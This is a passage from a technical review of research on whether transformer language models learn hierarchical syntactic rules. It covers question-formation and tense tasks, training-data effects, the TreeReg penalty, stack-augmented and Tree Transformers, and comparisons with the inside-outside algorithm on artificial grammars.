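| Seeds | 10 per depth | 5 | 4 |
| Average, questions | Below 90% | About 76% | 42.1% |
| Average, tense | Below 80% | About 75% | 47.2% |

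All three studies used vectors of length 512, eight examples per step and a learning rate of 0.0001. Depth may account for part of the gap on questions, where Nandi and colleagues used four layers instead of six. It can't explain the gap on tense, because Ahuja and colleagues also used four layers there. Nandi and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, over the first 50,000 steps and then lowered it gradually to zero, while Murty and colleagues reached the full rate after 10,000 steps. This difference could matter, but none of these studies tested its effect separately.

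Nandi and colleagues ran only four seeds, so bad luck could also explain their low scores. But even their best run reached only 66.9% on questions and 71.1% on tense, whereas Ahuja and colleagues had seeds that scored 100% on every task.

The studies also measure success differently. For each depth, Murty and colleagues counted the seeds whose accuracy "eventually crosses 80%", which would include runs whose accuracy later fell. Nandi and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training. The difference matters because accuracy often falls after rising.

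### Clauses between a subject and its verb

Qin and colleagues looked for the cause of this unreliability in the training data. They trained models with 50 random seeds on each version of the data, enough to tell a real difference from a few lucky runs. They focused on centre embedding, in which a clause separates a subject from its verb, as in "my walrus who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence such as "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end and the verb directly follows its subject.

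In the question data, centre embeddings appear only in the sentences that the model has to copy. Qin and colleagues kept all the question examples and changed the copied sentences. When every copied sentence had a centre embedding, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. When every copied sentence was right-branching, or there were no sentences to copy, none of the 50 training runs produced a model that learned the rule. In all these conditions, the models scored 100% on familiar sentence types.

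Their explanation is that right-branching sentences don't require much structure, because a model can get the verb right from the word or two before it. But to get "does" right in "my walrus who the dogs don't see does move", the model has to keep track of "my walrus" across a clause with its own subject and verb. Such clauses vary in length, so a rule based on nearby words would need many special cases, and a tree would describe the sentences more efficiently.

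In the tense task, even the examples the model has to transform can contain centre embeddings, as long as the nouns are all singular or all plural. "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here" fits both rules, while "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here" fits only the hierarchical one. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are here", and around chance on centre-embedded ones. At 50%, most seeds succeeded on both. Training on more relative clauses therefore also changed how the models handled prepositional phrases.

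On the tense task, sentences like "the keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table" helped more than sentences like "the keys that the bear uses are on the table". On the question task, the two types helped equally. These results fit less well with the explanation that keeping track of nested subjects and verbs is what matters. If it were, the second type should help most, because its clause has its own subject, "the bear", whereas "keys" is the subject of both verbs in the first type.

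### Runs that settle and runs that swing

On the original question data, Qin and colleagues found that training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences barely differed between seeds. Soon after the loss levelled off, every run scored 0% on the generalisation set, so all the models began with the linear rule. The runs then diverged. Generalisation accuracy rose in many of them but often swung widely, in some cases until the end of training.

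They measured these swings by total variation, a standard quantity in signal processing. It is the average change in generalisation accuracy from one checkpoint to the next, counting rises and falls alike:

```
total variation = (1/N) · sum over checkpoints t of | accuracy(t) − accuracy(t−1) |
```

where N is the number of checkpoints. A checkpoint every 2,000 steps gives 150 in a full run. A run that goes from 0% to 100% without ever falling back has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points, whether it climbs slowly or jumps all at once. A run that alternates between 40% and 60% at every checkpoint has a total variation of 20 points. The measure therefore picks out runs that go back and forth, and a single late rise hardly affects it.

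Qin and colleagues then built five datasets, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied sentences, in which the share of right-branching copied sentences ranged from 0% to 99%. In all five, the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy. Less stable runs tended to end further from both extremes. When 10% of the copied sentences were right-branching, some stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%, although they had the same data and settings.

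An average over seeds can therefore be misleading. A score of 75% might come from three runs that follow the hierarchical rule and one that follows the linear rule, or from four runs that never settle on either rule. The stopping point also matters, because an unstable run may score very differently a few thousand steps later.

Making just 1% of the copied sentences right-branching instead of centre-embedded sharply lowered the median accuracy. When 99% were right-branching, the models consistently followed the linear rule and scored 0%. But when Qin and colleagues removed the remaining centre-embedded sentences, accuracy rose to about 25%, the score for guessing among the four auxiliaries. So the models trained only on right-branching sentences had not learned the linear rule either. They needed a few centre-embedded sentences to settle on any rule for such sentences.

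It's not obvious why 1% should matter so much, because the question examples already contain 50,000 right-branching statements and 1% of the copied sentences adds only 500 more. The effect must depend on where these sentences appear as well as how many there are.

### How varied the sentences are

The number of different sentence structures matters too. Qin and colleagues define a dataset's diversity as its number of distinct syntax trees, ignoring the words, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "your zebra eats some apples" count as one tree. They fixed the number of centre-embedded copied sentences at 50,000 and varied only how many trees these sentences used.

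| Distinct trees | Training | What the models learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5 | Stable | The hierarchical rule, but only for sentence types close to the copied ones |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | No consistent rule, with large differences between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable | The hierarchical rule in general |

Qin and colleagues call the first case memorisation. To test this, they trained models on data where all the sentences to be copied had the same tree, then grouped the test sentences by how many changes it would take to turn their trees into that one. The models followed the hierarchical rule when forming questions from sentences with the same or a similar tree, but guessed when the tree was very different. When the copied sentences had five different trees, accuracy no longer depended on similarity.

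Training can therefore be stable without leading to a general rule. Stable runs ended at either 100% or 0% when datasets had the full variety of trees, but this pattern did not hold when they had only a few.

Diversity can also lead models to the linear rule. In a dataset where 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, Qin and colleagues varied the number of different trees among the remaining 1%. The same three stages appeared, but the models with the most varied data settled on the linear rule. Variety seems to determine whether a model adopts a general rule, and the balance of sentence types seems to determine which rule it adopts.

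Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, report a related effect on COGS, the task of translating artificial English sentences into logical forms. In one COGS test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test, as in "the pizza in the oven burned". Transformers usually do badly on this test, and several researchers had concluded that new structures are inherently hard for them. Performance improved when Moisio and colleagues added more ways of building a noun phrase to the training data. They also made over a hundred versions of SCAN, a simpler artificial task, that varied in diversity. Diversity correlated with generalisation to new structures as strongly as with generalisation to familiar words in new positions.

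They count the ways of building each type of phrase, not whole-sentence trees, so their numbers aren't comparable with those of Qin and colleagues. They found that superficial details, such as the order of terms in the logical forms, affected the results. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence about what transformers in general can learn.

### Does the preference come from the transformer or the data?

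Qin and colleagues argue that structural grokking arises from competition between two kinds of training data. Right-branching sentences favour the linear rule, and centre-embedded sentences favour the hierarchical one. If one kind dominates, the model soon learns the matching rule. If neither does, training is unstable, and the model can still switch rules late in training. The competing subnetworks that Ahuja and colleagues found inside one model may reflect these two parts of the data.

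They also criticise the simplicity argument of Ahuja and colleagues for not explaining why the hierarchical rule arrives late or why results differ between seeds. Competition explains the differences between seeds better. It less clearly explains why models shift from the linear rule to the hierarchical one, since competing sentences could in principle push them the other way. Networks often learn simpler patterns first, which might be why the linear rule appears earlier, but this explanation again relies on simplicity.

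These results count against the idea that transformers have a strong built-in preference for hierarchical rules. If they had one, at least a few of the 50 seeds should have learned the hierarchical question rule from ambiguous questions alone. Murty and colleagues had concluded that transformers may have "stronger inductive biases than previously believed", but their data included the centre-embedded sentences that turn out to be essential.

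The data can't be the whole explanation either, because the sequence-to-sequence transformers of Ahuja and colleagues trained on the same copied sentences, including the centre embeddings, and still did badly on questions. The evidence supports the claim that, when sentences requiring nested structure are common and varied enough, a transformer that has to predict every word tends to extend that structure to a task that doesn't require it. Qin and colleagues relate this to a debate about how children learn language, in which the linguist David Lightfoot argued that children can learn a rule from simple examples if the other sentences they hear are rich enough. The models' behaviour on questions is consistent with his argument.

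### A penalty based on parse trees

Nandi and colleagues trained their ordinary models mainly as a baseline for TreeReg, their training penalty that encourages a model to represent constituents independently of the surrounding words. TreeReg uses the independence score described earlier, which is highest when a span's vector is at right angles to those of the neighbouring words.

Suppose a parser splits a constituent, running from word i to word j, after word p. TreeReg gives every possible split q a score, s, which is the sum of the independence scores of the two resulting parts. The loss for this constituent is

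```
loss(i, j) = log[ sum over all splits q of exp s(i, q, j) ] − s(i, p, j)
```

This is the usual loss for picking one right answer from several. "Red apples are delicious" can split in three places. If all three have the same score, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. If training changes the scores to 1.2 for a split after "red", 1.9 after "apples" and 0.9 after "are", the loss falls to 0.62, because the correct split, after "apples", now has the highest score. Two-word constituents can split only one way, so they add nothing to the loss. Training sums the loss over all the constituents in the sentence and adds it to the ordinary next-word loss.

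TreeReg rewards the model for making the correct constituents more independent of their context than the alternatives, but doesn't force all constituents to be at right angles to their context. Nandi and colleagues took the trees from an automatic parser and applied the penalty to two of the eight heads in the second layer, once every 20 training steps. After training, the model needs no parser and runs exactly like an ordinary transformer.

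| | Ordinary | With TreeReg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, average accuracy | 42.1% | 99.6% |
| Questions, steps until accuracy settled | 460,000 | 43,000 |
| Tense, average accuracy | 47.2% | 90.4% |
| Tense, steps until accuracy settled | 427,000 | 391,000 |

These accuracies are close to the medians of 0.99 and 0.94 that McCoy and colleagues reported for tree-structured networks with correct parses. TreeReg also reduced the spread between seeds on questions from about 15 points to less than one.

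The gain over ordinary training is probably smaller than the table suggests, because this baseline is unusually weak. Compared with the 76% baseline from Ahuja and colleagues, the improvement on questions would be about 24 points instead of 57.5. The tenfold speed-up applies only to questions; on tense, TreeReg saved less than a tenth of the steps. The learning rate falls to zero at step 500,000, so accuracy has to settle near the end whether or not the model has finished learning. The step counts above 390,000 may therefore partly reflect the schedule.

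The penalty supplies information that the ambiguous questions lack. A correct parse of the copied sentence "my walrus who doesn't sing does move" groups the first five words into one constituent, and the model needs that grouping to find the main auxiliary. With the penalty, the model doesn't have to discover the grouping itself, but it still has to apply it to questions.

### TreeReg on ordinary text

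TreeReg's gains of 2.6 and 8.1 points were on BLiMP and SyntaxGym, two suites of grammar tests. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. SyntaxGym compares how surprising particular words are in different contexts. For example, "who" in "I know who you introduced to them" should be more surprising than "that" in "I know that you introduced to them".

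TreeReg raised SyntaxGym scores in four of the six groups of tests for the 16-layer model that Nandi and colleagues trained on news text. The largest gain, 17 points, was on licensing, which concerns words such as "any" that need a particular kind of context. The TreeReg model was slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting news text of the kind it was trained on, but better at predicting text from the Penn Treebank. With half the training text, it still beat the ordinary model's best SyntaxGym score by 4.4 points. Parses for 1% of the sentences were enough for some improvement.

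The benefits depended on which text the model was trained to predict. When Nandi and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on Wikipedia and used news sentences only for the penalty, the SyntaxGym score rose by 4.3 points, but perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 24% on the Penn Treebank. When they also trained the model to predict some of the news text, the SyntaxGym gain was 9.5 points and perplexity fell slightly.

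Another experiment tested whether TreeReg stops a large pre-trained model from learning shortcuts. Sheared Llama was trained further on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested on two harder datasets. One of them, MoNLI, has pairs such as "the man does not own a mammal" and "the man does not own a dog". The second sentence follows from the first, but not the other way round. A model that ignored "not" would get both directions wrong.

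| Test | Before further training | Ordinary training | With TreeReg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI, same sources | 35.5% | 65.9% | 68.1% |
| MoNLI | 50.3% | 1.9% | 43.5% |
| MED | 50% | 43.1% | 45.8% |

Ordinary training made the model wrong on almost every MoNLI example, and TreeReg prevented most of that damage. But its accuracy with TreeReg, 43.5%, is below the 50% that a model would get on a balanced test by always choosing the same one of the test's two labels. The result shows that the model relied less consistently on a shortcut, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had learned how negation works.

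### Adding a stack

TreeReg needs parses during training. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* distinguishes models that use explicit trees from those that build in structure by other means, such as a stack.

This 2026 study's list of explicit designs includes Transformer Grammars, which write a sentence's tree as a series of actions and restrict attention to match the tree. Designs that use a stack do not need parses.

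In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) tested whether transformers with a built-in stack learn hierarchical rules more readily. A stack is a store in which the last item added is the first removed. To process "my walrus who the dogs don't see does move", a program could put "my walrus" on the stack, add "the dogs" on top, and remove "the dogs" after their verb. "My walrus" would then be on top again when the program reached its verb, "does".

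Training adjusts a network by small amounts, so it can't work directly with all-or-nothing actions such as adding or removing an item. DuSell and Cotterell used two kinds of stack that avoid this problem. In a superposition stack, the network might assign a probability of 0.7 to adding an item, 0.2 to leaving the stack alone and 0.1 to removing an item, then mix the three resulting stacks in those proportions. A nondeterministic stack follows every possible sequence of actions at once and gives each a weight, so the network can keep several parses until later words favour one of them.

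They used five-layer transformers with about 200,000 parameters, roughly one-ninetieth the size of Ahuja and colleagues' question models, and replaced ordinary attention with a stack in one or two layers. They trained every network to predict all the words and ran each design five times. They stopped training when performance on familiar sentence types no longer improved, which left little time for structural grokking.

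DuSell and Cotterell also scored the outputs more strictly than most earlier studies, which took the model's most likely answer and checked only the first word of the question. They calculated the probability that the model would produce the whole correct question and the probability that it would start with the correct word. They did the same for the answers that the linear rule gives.

| Transformer | Whole question, hierarchical | Whole question, linear | First word, hierarchical | First word, linear |
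| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16.1% | 22.2% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% | 13.5% |

A correct first word was a poor sign that the plain transformer could form the question. The model chose the auxiliary required by the hierarchical rule more often than the one required by the linear rule, but it then completed the question correctly less than 1% of the time. When it started with the linear rule's auxiliary, it finished the question as that rule requires about 30% of the time. Its whole questions therefore matched the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one, although most matched neither.

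This casts some doubt on the high scores in the structural grokking and TreeReg studies, which also measure only first-word accuracy. DuSell and Cotterell list no whole-question scores for the transformers trained by Murty et al., Ahuja et al. and Qin et al. Those models were much larger and had far more training, so they may well complete their questions correctly, but first-word accuracy can't show that they do.

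Of the designs in the table, only the transformer with one nondeterministic stack produced the whole hierarchical question fairly often and the linear one hardly ever. Even so, it produced the hierarchical question less than a third of the time, and its results differed widely between runs. The benefit also varied by task. In a version of the tense task where every verb uses "do", the same design raised the share of fully correct outputs from 14.5% to 41.6%, but outputs that followed the linear rule were still more common, at 52.1%. On the original tense task, it scored 5.6%, slightly below the plain transformer's 7.9%. On German questions, plain transformers already chose the right first word 86.8% of the time, but no design produced the whole question correctly very often.

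### Trees that the transformer has to find itself

A Tree Transformer also learns without parses, but it builds constituents into attention. For each pair of neighbouring words, it computes the probability that they belong to the same constituent. It then multiplies the attention between any two words by the probabilities for all the neighbouring pairs from one word to the other. If the pairs in "red apples are delicious" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, attention between "red" and "apples" keeps 90% of its weight, while attention between "red" and "delicious" keeps 16%. The probabilities rise from layer to layer, so small constituents merge into larger ones.

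Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, pre-trained a Tree Transformer with the same general design as BERT and 124 million parameters on 51 million tokens (words or parts of words) from books and Wikipedia. For all words, the probabilities that neighbours belong to the same constituent came out close to 50% in the first layer, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third. The model's formulas produce those values when every word is linked equally to its left and right neighbours, so the model had barely used its ability to form constituents.

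Small differences between the probabilities still defined trees, and Ginn checked them on simple sentences. The model grouped "the" with the noun before adding the verb in about 93% of cases, as linguists would expect. But when there was an adjective, it grouped "the" with the adjective first about 82% of the time, separating "happy" from "dog" in "the happy dog". It treated a relative clause as one constituent in only about 5% of cases. Ginn suggests that the model may simply tend to merge the first two words of a sentence.

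The Tree Transformer's trees brought little benefit. Ginn trained models to detect agreement errors in ambiguous data, then tested them on sentences that the linear rule always gets wrong. Over ten runs, an ordinary transformer without pre-training had an average F1 of 67.4, compared with 66.1 for the Tree Transformer and 66.7 for its pre-trained version. On sentences with many nested clauses, the pre-trained Tree Transformer scored 57.4 and the ordinary transformer 56.1.

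The contrast with TreeReg suggests that the choice of tree matters more than whether a model has a tree-shaped mechanism. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) supports this by comparing models that generate each sentence together with its brackets. Models that used always-left or always-right branching brackets predicted text worse than those that used real parses, and did much worse on grammar tests. The benefit of real parses therefore can't come from the extra computation involved in processing longer, bracketed sentences.

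### What added structure can show about ordinary transformers

TreeReg shows that a standard transformer can hold tree-like vectors and generalise hierarchically at the same time, since the penalty leaves the architecture unchanged. It doesn't show that ordinary transformers generalise this way when they succeed. An ordinary model could find the main auxiliary another way, such as by keeping count of open clauses, and produce the same first word.

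The experiments on questions and tense also lack a control that would isolate the effect of the correct trees, because Nandi and colleagues tested random parses only on news text. A penalty based on random trees might speed up learning on questions too, by changing how the vectors spread out. In the stack experiments, DuSell and Cotterell measured the outputs, and we can't tell from a correct output whether the stack's contents matched the sentence's constituents.

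The large gain on questions does not establish that ordinary models had failed to organise themselves along the right tree. The weak baseline of Nandi and colleagues plausibly had failed to, but Murty and colleagues found roughly correct trees even in models that did not generalise. The penalty may have strengthened a structure that was already there, or it may have created one in the two heads it acted on while the rest of the model worked differently.

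On more natural text, better general grammar doesn't guarantee better results on the decisive sentences. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* added three kinds of bias, two specific to language and one more general, to language models trained on text like what children encounter. The biases substantially improved overall grammar scores but did not consistently help with question formation and the other rules for which children hear little direct evidence. Different biases helped with different rules.

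## What procedure do transformers learn when the grammar is known?

Researchers who write a grammar themselves can calculate the best possible guess for the next word and the steps that lead to it, which nobody can do exactly for English. They can then check whether a transformer follows the same steps. For the grammars in this section, only half of those steps go up the tree from the words.

Researchers usually use a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rewriting rules with probabilities, to generate sentences together with their parse trees. A program starts from a symbol for the whole sentence and applies randomly chosen rules until only words remain. The transformer is given the words but not the trees.

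### The inside-outside algorithm

Take a grammar with one symbol, S, one word, "a", and two rules:

```
S → S S   with probability 0.4
S → a     with probability 0.6
```

The string "aaa" has two trees, [[a a] a] and [a [a a]]. Each uses the first rule twice and the second three times, so its probability is 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.03456. Long strings have too many trees to list, but the inside-outside algorithm gets the same answers by working with spans.

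The inside probability of a span is the probability that an S rewrites to exactly the words in that span. The algorithm starts with the shortest spans:

```
inside(a)    = 0.6
inside(aa)   = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144
inside(aaa)  = 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.144 + 0.144 × 0.6) = 0.06912
```

The last line adds up the two ways to split the string, and the result is twice 0.03456, as it should be.

The outside probability of a span is the probability that the grammar produces everything around the span, with an S standing in its place. This pass starts from the whole string, whose outside probability is 1, and works down. The first two words of "aaa" can form a constituent only if the top S became S S and the right-hand S produced the third word:

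```
outside(first two words) = 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
```

Multiplying the two gives 0.144 × 0.24 = 0.03456, the probability of producing "aaa" with the first two words as a constituent. Dividing this by the total probability of "aaa", 0.06912, gives 0.5, the probability that the first two words form a constituent given the string.

With several symbols, the algorithm keeps a value for each symbol A and each span from word i to word j:

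```
inside(A, i, j) = Σ over rules A → B C and splits k of
                  P(A → B C) × inside(B, i, k) × inside(C, k+1, j)
```

The outside value is a sum over every possible parent and sibling of the span. Each term is the product of the parent's outside value, the rule's probability and the sibling's inside value.

The inside probability of "aa" is 0.144 wherever it occurs, but the probability that the first two words form a constituent depends on the rest of the string. It is 1 in "aa", 0.5 in "aaa" and 0.4 in "aaaa", where two of the five trees group them together.

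Guessing a hidden word also requires outside values. Suppose the verb is missing from "the keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". The outside value at the gap is higher for a plural verb than for a singular one, because the subject, "keys", is plural. A model can make the best possible guess by multiplying each outside value by the probability that this kind of verb appears as "are", "is" or another word. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, proved that on text from a PCFG no method of filling in hidden words can achieve a lower loss than inside-outside.

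### Why an ideal predictor would depend on context

The inside pass resembles a tree-structured network because it computes the value of a span from the values of its parts, though it considers all the trees at once while the network follows one. The outside pass has no counterpart in such a network. It sends information from the whole sentence back down to the parts, and an encoder that predicts masked words perfectly must have that information in its final vectors.

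Tree projection looks for constituents whose final vectors hardly change when a mask hides the surrounding words. An ideal predictor could fail that test even if it used the grammar's trees at every step. High dependence on context is therefore weak evidence that a transformer uses no tree. A purely bottom-up tree network also describes at best half the computation.

The vectors might depend on context even before the outside pass begins. In the transformer that Zhao and colleagues designed to run the algorithm, the vector at each word stores the inside values of all the spans that start or end there. In "red apples are delicious", the vector at "apples" would hold values for "red apples" and "apples are". Each value depends only on its own span, but changing "are" would change the value for "apples are", and so change the vector.

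### Parsing information in trained models

The exact design is far too big to describe BERT. It uses one layer for each span length on the way up and another on the way down. For a 25-word sentence and a 1,600-symbol grammar estimated from the Penn Treebank, it needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and vectors of length 80,000. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of length 768. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads per layer to 15 by keeping only the most frequent symbols and compressing their values. This lowered the F1 of the resulting parses from 78.8 to 71.3, still far above the score of below 40 for right-branching trees. The smaller design still needs 51 layers for a 25-word sentence.

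They then trained encoders from scratch to fill in hidden words in sentences generated by the English grammar. These sentences follow the grammar but make no sense, so a model can't use their meaning to parse them. A small neural probe recovered trees from the vectors of a 12-layer encoder with an F1 of 73.7. Inside-outside, which is given the grammar, scored 81.6, and probes of the encoder's input vectors scored below 41. Another probe estimated how likely each span was to be a constituent. On Penn Treebank sentences, its estimates correlated with those of inside-outside at 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans.

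A probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the vectors. As a control, Zhao and colleagues gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. At layer 9, a linear probe predicted how the depth of the tree changes from word to word with 80% accuracy, and the random labels with 60%. At the input layer, its accuracy was 61% for the depth changes and 76% for the random labels. So the later layers seem to contain information about the parse that the probe could not easily have supplied.

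It is less clear that the encoders obtained this information by running inside-outside. An encoder with only three layers did almost as well as the 12-layer one, with an F1 of 72.6 and a correlation of 0.75 for ten-word spans. The inside-outside design needs two layers per word, so three layers are far too few to run it. These encoders must reach similar results in fewer steps, which could be a faster parsing method or a collection of statistical shortcuts.

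English grammar may also be too easy to force a transformer to parse. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, report that a model with about 100,000 parameters can learn a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank with good accuracy, because the sentences are short and the phrase a word belongs to can often be identified from neighbouring word classes. They designed harder grammars that use seven levels of symbols to produce strings hundreds of characters long from a three-character alphabet. A short stretch of such a string could have come from many constituents, so the wider context is needed to identify the right one.

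Allen-Zhu and Li trained left-to-right models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on about 4.9 billion characters. The models could usually complete a string without breaking the grammar. The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the constituent that contained each character, at every level of the tree. On the hardest grammar, the probes were right 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the level, for a model that used the distances between characters instead of their absolute positions. For an untrained model, the range was 45% to 71%.

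A left-to-right model can't identify a constituent for certain before it ends, and the models stored this information at the constituent's last character. To combine a constituent ending at position i with its right-hand neighbour ending at position j, a parser working at j would have to fetch the result from i. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average effect of distance from the attention weights and found that the remainder favoured this kind of step, from the end of one constituent to the end of the one before it. They call this strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, a family of methods, including inside-outside, that solve a long span by reusing stored answers for shorter ones. They also say it is nearly impossible to tell which version a model has learned, because the same calculations can run in an enormous number of orders.

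One of Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison models weakens the argument from attention. Each of its heads averages over a fixed number of preceding characters, whatever they are, so it can't pick out the end of a constituent. Yet on the hardest grammar, the model predicted the next character more accurately than the ordinary GPT-2 design, and probes could read the constituents from its vectors as well as from those of the best models. The abstract of the 2025 journal version describes uniform attention as "surprisingly effective". Transformers can evidently handle these grammars with attention that follows constituents, but they don't need it.

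The training task also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained an encoder to fill in hidden characters, probes identified the largest constituents 77.5% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the left-to-right model. Their explanation is that the nearest 20 or so characters are usually enough to guess a hidden one. Inside-outside may be optimal for this task, but a model can get most of the accuracy without working out the top of the tree.

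### Exact inference when every sentence has the same tree

Researchers can compare a transformer with the ideal algorithm more precisely if every sentence has the same known tree shape. The model still has to infer the hidden symbols at the nodes, but not how the words are grouped. The inside-outside algorithm then reduces to belief propagation, which passes probabilities up the tree and back down.

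In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences of 16 symbols through four rounds of replacing every symbol with two. They trained a four-layer encoder with one head per layer to fill in a hidden symbol. Its predicted probabilities closely matched the exact ones, although it was trained only on the correct symbols and not on their probabilities. The match was weaker, but still strong, on random sequences very different from the training data.

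They also tested the encoder on data that differed from its training data. They cut the higher branches of the tree, so that distant symbols were no longer related in the usual way. On this data, an encoder trained on uncut trees was less accurate than the best possible method, and exactly as accurate as belief propagation that wrongly assumed the trees were uncut. This is better evidence that the encoder and belief propagation share a procedure than high accuracy alone, because an encoder that relied on unrelated shortcuts would be unlikely to lose the same amount of accuracy as belief propagation at every cut.

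The encoder learned the tree's levels from the bottom up. Its predictions first agreed with a version of belief propagation that uses only relations within small blocks of symbols, then with versions that cover increasingly large blocks. Probes of the trained encoder showed a similar order across its layers, with each layer adding roughly one level of the tree.

Belief propagation goes up four levels of the tree and then back down four, but the encoder had only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues designed a transformer that does both passes at once by keeping extra intermediate results in its vectors on the way up. They don't claim that the trained encoder works in exactly this way, but the design shows that a model can pass context back to individual words without a separate downward phase.

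*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar division of labour in models that predict the next symbol. Early layers pick up local patterns, and later layers combine them into a compact summary. The paper also gives a design whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, as one would expect if each layer handled one level of a balanced binary tree. Such a tree has four levels for 16 symbols and ten for 1,024. Trained models closely resembled this design in their predictions and internal vectors. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), the result shows that for fixed trees the upward pass is enough, with the downward pass reduced to a single final layer.

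These models come closest to computing like a bottom-up tree network. But a model trained on a single tree shape can learn from position alone which symbols to combine. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) points out that such a model never has to parse. Position isn't enough in English, where the third and fourth words form a constituent in some sentences but not in others.

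### What changes when the tree varies

The random hierarchy model is a family of artificial grammars with randomly chosen rules. Each grammar has a fixed number of levels and the same number of symbols at each level, and every symbol can expand into any of several sequences of symbols from the level below. If all these sequences have the same length, every sentence has the same tree shape. In the varying-tree version, a symbol can expand into two or three symbols.

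Parley (2026) used a three-level grammar of this second kind in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. A one-level tree can have two shapes. A two-level tree joins two or three one-level trees, which gives 2² + 2³ = 12 shapes, and a three-level tree joins two or three two-level trees, which gives 12² + 12³ = 1,872. Left-to-right transformers had to predict the last symbol of sentences with 8 to 27 symbols. Parley tested them on trees in which every node has three parts, a shape found in only about one in 8,000 training sentences.

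The loss fell in steps, and Parley could explain each one. At first, the models used only the last few symbols. Suppose a sentence ends in x, y and an unknown symbol. All three may come from one three-part rule, or the last two may come from a two-part rule while x belongs to the constituent before. A model that can't tell these cases apart has a loss of about

```
ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 1.21      with v = 8 symbols per level and f = 1/4
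```

where f is the share of all possible pairs or triples that the grammar allows. Once the model recognises the preceding constituent, it knows where the last one begins, and the loss falls to ln(vf) = 0.69. Later drops occurred when the models began to use the second and third levels of rules.

Probes supported this explanation, because the hidden symbol a model needed for each drop became readable from its vectors at the matching stage of training. Parley examined one snapshot for each of four stages, taken after about 1,000, 16,000, 262,000 and, for the top level, 2.1 million training steps.

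In models with 6 and 12 layers, probes could read the highest-level symbol by the middle layer, and the prediction of the last symbol kept improving through the second half of the layers. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second as the outside pass. By contrast, three layers were enough for models trained on a single tree shape, and each layer completed one level of the prediction. On varying trees, three-layer models never reached the best possible loss, even after around ten million steps.

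A transformer that has to work out the tree therefore seems to need extra layers to pass context back down the tree. If ordinary language models are similar, that is another reason, besides the layer-by-layer results of Nandi and colleagues, to look for trees in the middle layers instead of the final one.

All of these experiments used a single grammar, and the models trained only on the last position of each sentence, whereas a normal language model predicts a word at every position. The labels "inside" and "outside" are also an interpretation. A prediction that improves from layer to layer fits an outside pass, but also other ways of combining the same information.

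### One level at a time or all at once?

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, seem to have found the opposite pattern. They divide a grammar into subgrammars, each containing the rules that can apply inside one kind of constituent. They prove that a language model's excess loss, the loss beyond the unavoidable minimum, is the sum of the excess losses from these subgrammars. For example, if every sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, the total is the excess loss from the noun phrase plus that from the verb phrase. When they trained small transformers, the loss on all the subgrammars fell in parallel, whereas children master simple structures first.

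Schulz and colleagues compare this with an earlier study that found learning in stages. They point out that its grammars had no recursion (no constituent could contain another of its own kind) and that its models predicted only the last symbol. Both are also true of Parley's experiments. The results may also be compatible, because a subgrammar is different from a level. A model could improve on noun phrases and verb phrases at the same time while learning the lower levels of each before the higher ones.

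Their theorem takes a simpler form if the model is "context insensitive", meaning that it predicts the words of a constituent in the same way whatever came before. Tree projection looks for the corresponding invariance in the model's vectors. A PCFG expands each constituent independently of its surroundings, so once the constituent is identified, the words before it don't help predict the words inside it. The small transformers remained context insensitive as the prefix grew longer, but not when the constituent was very deeply nested. Such nesting is rare in the training data, so these failures have little effect on the average loss.

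Schulz and colleagues also trained some models on one subgrammar before the full grammar. This lowered the final loss only for models that were tiny relative to the grammar, but it consistently produced vectors that better reflected the division into subgrammars. So two transformers can predict about equally well and still differ in how closely their vectors follow the grammar.

### What a transformer can compute in principle

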